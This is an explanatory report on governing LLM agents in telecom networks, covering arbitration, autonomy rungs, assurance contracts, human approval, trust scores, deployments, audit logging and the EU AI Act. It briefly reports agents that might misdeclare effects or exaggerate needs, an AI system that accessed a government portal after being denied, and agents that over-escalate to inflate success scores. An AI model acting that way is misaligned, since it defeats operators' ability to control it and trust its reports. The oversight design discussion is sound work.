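If a model takes 0.5 seconds in a one-second control loop and the command takes 0.02 seconds, at most 0.48 seconds remain for the conflict check. Comparing every pair of 100 controllers would take 4,950 comparisons, so Belter and Głąbowski propose checking only controllers that share a dependency and running slower analysis in the background. They have not yet measured how many conflicts their design would catch, how many good actions it would block, or how long the checks would take.

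### Central arbitration and negotiation

Someone or something has to decide which action gives way. With central arbitration, one authority applies the operator's rules. With negotiation, the agents exchange proposals until they agree. The NGMN Alliance bases the choice on risk and reach. Agents may settle conflicts of limited impact between themselves, while conflicts that cross domains, carry high risk or touch on policy typically need a higher-level agent or an agreed governance process. Applied to some illustrative conflicts, its criteria would give:

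| Conflict | Why it matters | Who should resolve it |
|---|---|---|
| Agents for two neighbouring cells want handover biases that differ by 1 dB | One domain, low risk, easy to reverse | The two agents, within their hard limits |
| The radio and core network agents blame an outage on different faults and propose different repairs | Crosses domains | A higher-level agent that sees both |
| An emergency service needs capacity promised to a paying customer | High risk and a question of policy | The operator's priority policy, or a person if it doesn't cover the case |

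Arbitration is faster and easier to predict than negotiation. AURA's checks took negligible time compared with the quarter of a second needed to apply a change. Each offer in a negotiation between language models needs at least one model call. Three offers from each side would take 6.6 seconds at the 1.1 seconds per step that GPT-4.1 took in the MX-AI tests. Belter and Głąbowski therefore reserve negotiation for conflicts that leave enough time for it.

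Agents that negotiate can find solutions that a simple arbiter misses. In the AURA deadlock, an agent requesting more blocks and the agent controlling the cap could agree to raise both the number of blocks and the cap. The arbiter would still have to check the agreement, because it could harm a third party.

Both methods depend on agents reporting honestly. An agent that exaggerates its needs could win more capacity in a negotiation, and AURA relies on agents to declare the effects of their actions correctly. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang suggest comparing declared effects with actual effects and isolating agents whose declarations are wrong.

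The NGMN Alliance's criteria are harder to apply when a service spans two operators, because neither has authority over the other. *AI-Native Orchestration in the 6G Continuum* (Carballo González, Chergui and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the operators' agents negotiate directly. Limits based on what the network can physically deliver apply before the agents start negotiating, and digital twins estimate the risk of each option. The operators would still need to agree in advance on a deadline and on what happens if the agents miss it. Keeping the existing allocation is a reasonable default for a request that can wait, but an emergency call that crosses between two networks needs a rule that works without negotiation.

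## How much authority operators give the model

An operator has to decide how much a model may do before a person checks its work. The C0 to C4 grades described earlier differ mainly in who approves an action. But two agents that both act "within guardrails" can have very different tools and checks, so the operator also has to specify those.

### The autonomy ladder

Bilal and colleagues define each level of authority, which they call a rung, by the tools and checks that come with it:

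Aₖ = (Tₖ(read), Tₖ(write), Gₖ)

Here k is the number of the rung. T(read) is the set of tools for gathering evidence, T(write) is the set of tools for changing the network, and G is the set of checks that the agent can't bypass. The ladder has four rungs:

1. A copilot searches and summarises.
2. An analyst diagnoses faults.
3. A planner-executor drafts changes and carries out a few approved kinds.
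4. A closed-loop controller repairs faults continuously within a narrow range of actions.

Suppose Cell 7 starts dropping calls soon after a configuration change. The same fault-repair agent could work on rung 2 or rung 3, with these illustrative settings:

| | Rung 2: analyst | Rung 3: planner-executor |
|---|---|---|
| Tools for reading | Alarms, logs, call statistics, record of recent changes | The same |
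| Tools for writing | None | Draft a change; restore one cell's previous configuration |
| Checks | Each conclusion cites a log or measurement; conflicting evidence goes to an engineer | The same, plus: policy permits the change, neighbouring cells have room for Cell 7's users during a restart, and a copy of the current configuration exists |

On rung 2, the agent reports that the change probably caused the dropped calls, and an engineer restores the old configuration. On rung 3, the agent restores the old configuration itself if every check passes. If Cell 8 is too full to take Cell 7's users, the gate blocks the restoration and the agent has to escalate, even though its diagnosis is correct.

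The same model can operate at both levels of authority. The operator raises the agent's authority by giving it tools, and must add checks each time.

### The assurance contract

The ladder doesn't specify what evidence an agent needs before it acts, or how it should undo a change. Bilal and colleagues add both in what they call an operational assurance contract:

contract = (T, R, G, U, B)

For the rung 3 agent, the five parts might be:

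- **T, tools:** separate lists for reading, proposing and executing, because an agent that can only draft a change has far less power than one that can apply it.
- **R, required evidence:** call statistics less than two minutes old, and a log that rules out a power failure.
- **G, gates:** the checks in the table.
- **U, rollout, rollback and audit:** restore one cell, watch it for ten minutes, reapply the newer configuration if calls keep dropping, and record every step.
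- **B, budgets:** at most 12 queries, five minutes and one restored cell per hour.

The operator uses the agent's trace, the ordered record of its tool calls and their results, to judge whether the agent followed the contract. A successful repair can therefore still break the contract. For example, the agent might restore the configuration without ruling out a power failure and happen to be right. The KPIs would look the same as after a sound diagnosis, but the operator could see from the trace that the agent lacked evidence for its diagnosis.

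Budgets also force an agent to stop and escalate when it is making no progress. Bilal and colleagues point out that an agent could run forever if it keeps producing empty plans, because these may never use up a budget. A limit on elapsed time would prevent this.

The contract is a template for designing agents and reporting on them. Bilal and colleagues don't claim that anyone has built or tested every part of it on every rung.

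### Less evidence on the higher rungs

For their survey, Bilal and colleagues collected 185 sources up to August 2026. Only 28 directly evaluated language models on network or IT operations, and 13 of those presented operational systems:

| Rung | Systems | Where researchers evaluated them |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 1 | Connected to a production system |
| Analyst | 7 | Five connected to production, one in a controlled setting, one early live prototype |
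| Planner-executor | 5 | One operational case, four in controlled settings |
| Closed-loop controller | 0 | |

Four of the five planner-executors made limited changes. None of the studies tested the full sequence of proposal, independent verification, execution and rollback.

In this survey, evidence becomes scarcer as authority grows, but this doesn't show that agents perform worse on higher rungs. Companies let researchers try read-only tools on production systems first, so the same pattern would appear even if the more powerful agents worked well. The numbers are also small, and some companies never publish what they run. Still, none of the surveyed systems offers a precedent for an operator that wants to put an agent on rung 4.

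### Approval for every change or only for exceptions

*A Framework for LLM Agent-Assisted Network Management with Human-in-the-Loop* (Cui, Xing and Zhang, 2026) treats human review as necessary for safety and accountability. Under this working draft for the Internet Research Task Force's network management group, an engineer must approve a model's configuration before it reaches the network. At Level 4, by contrast, people handle only intents, policies and exceptions.

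Cui and colleagues argue that a recommendation can be valid in form but unsafe, for example because it relies on old measurements or ignores a maintenance window. Ordinary software can catch many such errors. Their better argument concerns knowledge that may not be in any database, such as an exception for one customer or how much risk the local team will accept. If a hospital phones to ask for no network changes during surgery, the engineer who took the call may be the only person who knows about the request.

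The case for Level 4 rests on speed and volume. Suppose an agent proposes 200 changes a day and an engineer needs three minutes to review each one. The reviews would take ten hours a day and delay every repair by at least three minutes.

Requiring an engineer to approve every proposal can also cause delay without giving much protection, because the engineer may start approving proposals unread. If one proposal in 200 is bad, an engineer who does this is still right 99.5% of the time. Bilal and colleagues list fatigue, time pressure, unclear ownership and automation bias (the tendency to trust a machine's suggestion too readily) among the reasons approval fails.

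Having engineers handle only exceptions also has drawbacks. After months of correct operation, they may lose track of what the agent is doing and step in late. They may also lose diagnostic skill, since they would see only the hardest faults and get no practice on ordinary ones. Bilal and colleagues suggest regular manual exercises and training on replays of past incidents.

There is little data to settle this. Bilal and colleagues found no study focused mainly on how people work with operational language-model agents over a long period. Cui and colleagues list time pressure and automation bias as open research questions.

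Better information would help engineers review changes properly. Cui and colleagues propose showing engineers the reasons for a change, any missing data, a confidence score and a forecast of what happens if nobody acts, because they consider confidence scores alone insufficient. Bilal and colleagues would also include the completed checks, the plan for a small first rollout and the conditions for rollback. For Cell 7, the forecast may be the most useful item, because the engineer can use it to judge whether there is time to investigate.

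If people handle only exceptions, safety depends on whether the agent knows when to stop. Bilal and colleagues propose a measure for this:

stop score = P(stops when evidence is insufficient) − P(stops when evidence is sufficient)

In their made-up example, an agent faces 100 replayed incidents, and testers have removed one kind of evidence from 50 of them. The agent stops in 42 of the 50 incomplete cases and 6 of the 50 complete ones, so its score is 0.84 − 0.12 = 0.72. An agent that always stops or never stops scores zero. The operator should look at both rates as well as the score. This agent carries on without enough evidence in the other 8 incomplete cases (16%), and at Level 4 an engineer might never see them.

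### Authority that engineers can withdraw

Operators can compromise by approving kinds of action in advance and letting the agent take them on its own. *Governance Framework for AI-Mediated Autonomous Network Device Management* (Smith and Pai, 2026) applies this approach to agents that repair routers and similar equipment. Developers write a fixed catalogue of repairs, and the operator picks which ones the agent may use without asking. The agent may not change this list or any of its own safety settings, even if the language model recommends it.

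An engineer can revoke the agent's authority at any time, and the agent may not delay this or ask for confirmation. A separate pause function stops repairs but keeps monitoring and alerts running. Before each repair, the agent saves the state of the one resource it is about to change. Afterwards it takes new measurements, and if the fault has not improved, it reverses the repair and calls an engineer.

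When the agent is unsure whether an action will help, it must do nothing and escalate. Smith and Pai reason that a missed repair generally costs less than a wrong one. Two further rules apply the same caution to large incidents:

- If the agent can't reach a person through any channel, it may only monitor.
- If two or more critical faults of certain kinds appear in the same round of measurements, it must make no repairs, because the routers may be working out new routes and a change could interfere.

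These rules withdraw the agent's authority in many of the outages where a fast repair would help most. A cut cable that breaks two routing sessions would trigger the second rule, and an outage that also blocks the alerts would trigger the first. The rules are defensible because operators have the least evidence about how agents behave in large outages, but a network run under them is far from the self-healing network expected at Level 4.

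Smith and Pai's emergency stop is more questionable because it would end all the agent's operations immediately. The NGMN Alliance requires an orderly shutdown, which is safer if a change is half finished. Smith and Pai's proposal is an individual Internet-Draft that was due to expire by late September 2026.

### Trust scores and rare conditions

The NGMN Alliance expects operators to adopt Level 4 only when they trust the AI as much as they trust a skilled human operator. It recommends that operators first run a Level 4 system under supervision, which in effect makes it Level 3, and then supervise it less as trust grows.

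Each agent would have a trust score based on measures such as the accuracy of its decisions, the success rate of its changes and its false alarms. A good score would earn it more responsibility. A related reputation record would combine ratings from several parties and give recent behaviour more weight, with thresholds that determine what the agent may access. The NGMN Alliance acknowledges that the industry is still debating how to measure trust, including whether agents should need something like a driving licence.

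Phasing is sensible because it produces evidence from the operator's own network, but a good record under supervision partly reflects the engineers' work. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 proposals, engineers reject 30 bad ones, and five of the remaining 970 fail. The applied changes succeed 99.5% of the time. Without the engineers, the agent would have succeeded 96.5% of the time and failed about seven times as often. To judge the agent itself, the operator therefore has to score every proposal, including the rejected ones.

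A high average success rate can also hide failures in rare conditions. Suppose one decision in 500 comes during a major outage, and the agent gets half of those wrong but only one in 1,000 of the others. Its overall success rate is still 99.8%. There is a 37% chance that it makes no mistakes during an outage in its first 1,000 decisions, in which case its record would not show the problem.

Looking at outages separately helps, but there are few of them. If the agent has handled two outages, both correctly, the Wilson interval used earlier still allows a failure rate of up to 66%. The agent would need to handle 35 outages without a failure to bring that limit below 10%. At one outage a month, this would take almost three years, and the operator would probably update the agent several times in that period. Giving recent behaviour more weight makes sense for an agent that changes, but it also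 discounts the few outages on record.

The operator could instead vary the agent's authority with network conditions. An agent that has performed well in normal traffic could repair single cells without approval in those conditions, but need approval again during an outage. Bilal and colleagues recommend deliberately injecting faults into test systems, since real incidents are rare and costly. These tests can supply the missing outage cases if they resemble real outages.

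A score based on success alone also rewards an agent for escalating every hard case, which raises its success rate but gives engineers more work. The stop score would reveal this because it falls when an agent stops without good reason.

### What operators run

In *Autonomous networks are one thing*, Pearce (2026) says that telecom agents in November 2026 analyse network data, identify faults and recommend actions. He describes making and executing decisions without people as a longer-term ambition. In RCR Wireless News' *The Agentic Network* (2026), Orange's Philippe Ensarguet sets out a similar path in four stages: assisting people, recommending actions, acting within defined boundaries, and coordinating operations across domains. He argues that operators have to earn trust and prove the business value at each stage.

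Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison, an Indonesian operator, uses agents to manage faults in the wireless, microwave and IP domains, which account for 80% of its network incidents. The operator has reported results, and TM Forum presents the agents as the basis of a Catalyst, its name for a joint demonstration project.

| Operator | Status | What the agents do | Changes without approval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
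| Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison | Deployment | Monitor the network, find causes of faults, dispatch tasks | Not specified | 20% improvement in repair time, 19% fewer incidents |
| Orange | Described path | Progress from assisting people to acting within boundaries | Part of the third stage | No figures given |
| Swisscom, with Cisco | Laboratory test of Aether | Plan tests of proposed changes and run them on a digital twin | None: critical deployment decisions stay with the operator | Blocked 94% of faulty changes and about half of good ones |

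TM Forum's description of the Indosat system mentions "end-to-end autonomous execution", but the steps it lists run from monitoring and fault isolation to root-cause analysis and dispatching tasks. An agent could do all of these without permission to change any network settings. The system may therefore be closer to rung 2 than the Level 4 label suggests.

Indosat also reports 56% fewer "loss hours", 20% fewer major incidents and a 30% more efficient operations centre. The agents probably don't explain all of this. If loss hours are roughly the number of incidents multiplied by their average length, 19% fewer incidents and 20% faster repairs would cut them by about 35%. The rest would need another cause, such as fewer users affected by each incident.

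Traffic rose by 29% and consumer complaints fell by 52%, but new equipment or different prices could also have contributed. TM Forum gives no time period and no comparison with a part of the network without the agents. The repair times are the best evidence that the agents help, because repairing faults is their job.

### Records and responsibility

An operator also has to be able to show afterwards what an agent did. Pearce asks how much autonomy is safe if the operator can't prove what the agent did, why, and whether it stayed within its limits. He mentions a recent incident in which an AI system accessed an Australian government portal after its initial request was denied. Pearce says TM Forum wants to "turn trust into proof". Daws (2026) reports in *TM Forum calls for controls on telecoms AI agents* that the organisation is urging operators to limit agents' authority and verify their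 actions.

That requires good records. Bilal and colleagues and Cui and colleagues propose overlapping lists of what to keep:

| Item | Bilal and colleagues | Cui and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence the model used | Identifiers and sources | Input data, retrieved documents and choice of model |
| Rules in force | Version of the policy | Relevant configuration files |
| Actions | Every tool call with its output; changes proposed and made | Final command and type of operation |
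| Checks | The results that permitted the action | No separate field |
| Approval | Approver's role, decision and the material reviewed | Decision (approve, reject, modify or defer), time and the agent's identifier |

Neither list explicitly includes the name of the engineer who approved the change, which an operator would need in order to find out later what that person knew. The policy version matters just as much, because if Cell 7's repair overloaded Cell 8, an investigator has to know whether the load limit that night was 80% or 90%. Bilal and colleagues recommend tamper-evident logging, which reveals any later changes to the log.

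They would also count approvals, modifications, rejections, overrides and emergency bypasses separately, which can show when review has become a formality. For example, an engineer who approves 400 changes in a row, each within ten seconds, is probably not reading them.

Bilal and colleagues hold the deployment's owner responsible, since the owner chose the agent's authority, the gates, the monitoring and the means of recovery. This seems fairer than blaming the engineer who approved the agent's 200th proposal of the day. Teams that share an incident also need a written list of who controls which tools and policies.

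The NGMN Alliance reviewed standards work by TM Forum, 3GPP, ETSI, the IETF and others. It concluded that existing frameworks don't sufficiently address how engineers receive escalations or how they check, override and adjust an agent's decisions while it runs. It also found no detailed framework for governing agents from introduction and certification to continuous monitoring.

The Indosat project alone drew on 14 TM Forum guides and interfaces, so a shortage of documents isn't the cause. The NGMN Alliance is more concerned that standards bodies work separately. A2A is a general protocol for communication between agents, and the Alliance calls its telecom extension promising but possibly controversial because it adds another variant. If an operator uses agents from several suppliers, incompatible variants could leave gaps in the record wherever one agent hands work to another.

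### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on systems it classes as high-risk. As the law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains, these include systems intended as safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure. Operators were due to face these duties from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them days before that date. According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), they now apply from 2 December 2027.

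Whether a network agent is a safety component depends partly on its purpose. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made the change, also narrows the definition. Recital 7 describes a safety function as preventing or reducing risks to people's health and safety or to property. It excludes systems intended solely for purposes such as performance optimisation, service efficiency or automation. An agent that only tunes handovers for faster downloads would therefore seem to have no safety function, although a recital explains a law's aims and doesn't itself set a binding rule.

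SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* explains that, in the European Commission's interpretation, a system can also qualify if its failure would endanger health, safety or property, whatever its purpose. An agent that puts cells to sleep to save energy could meet this test if a mistake might cut off emergency calls. The Commission published its draft guidelines in May 2026, before the EU adopted the narrower definition, so the final version could treat such an agent differently.

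Adding human approval does not by itself take a system out of the high-risk class. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) classify systems by their intended purpose, so an agent that needs approval for every change and one that acts alone could both be high-risk. High-risk systems must have human oversight. An engineer's involvement can help a system avoid the classification only as evidence that its task is narrow or preparatory, which may exempt it. A copilot that gathers logs is much more likely to qualify for this exemption than a planner-executor.

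The draft also treats linked agents as one system if together they serve a high-risk purpose. An operator that divides diagnosis, planning and execution among three agents would have to assess all three together, even if one of them only reads logs.
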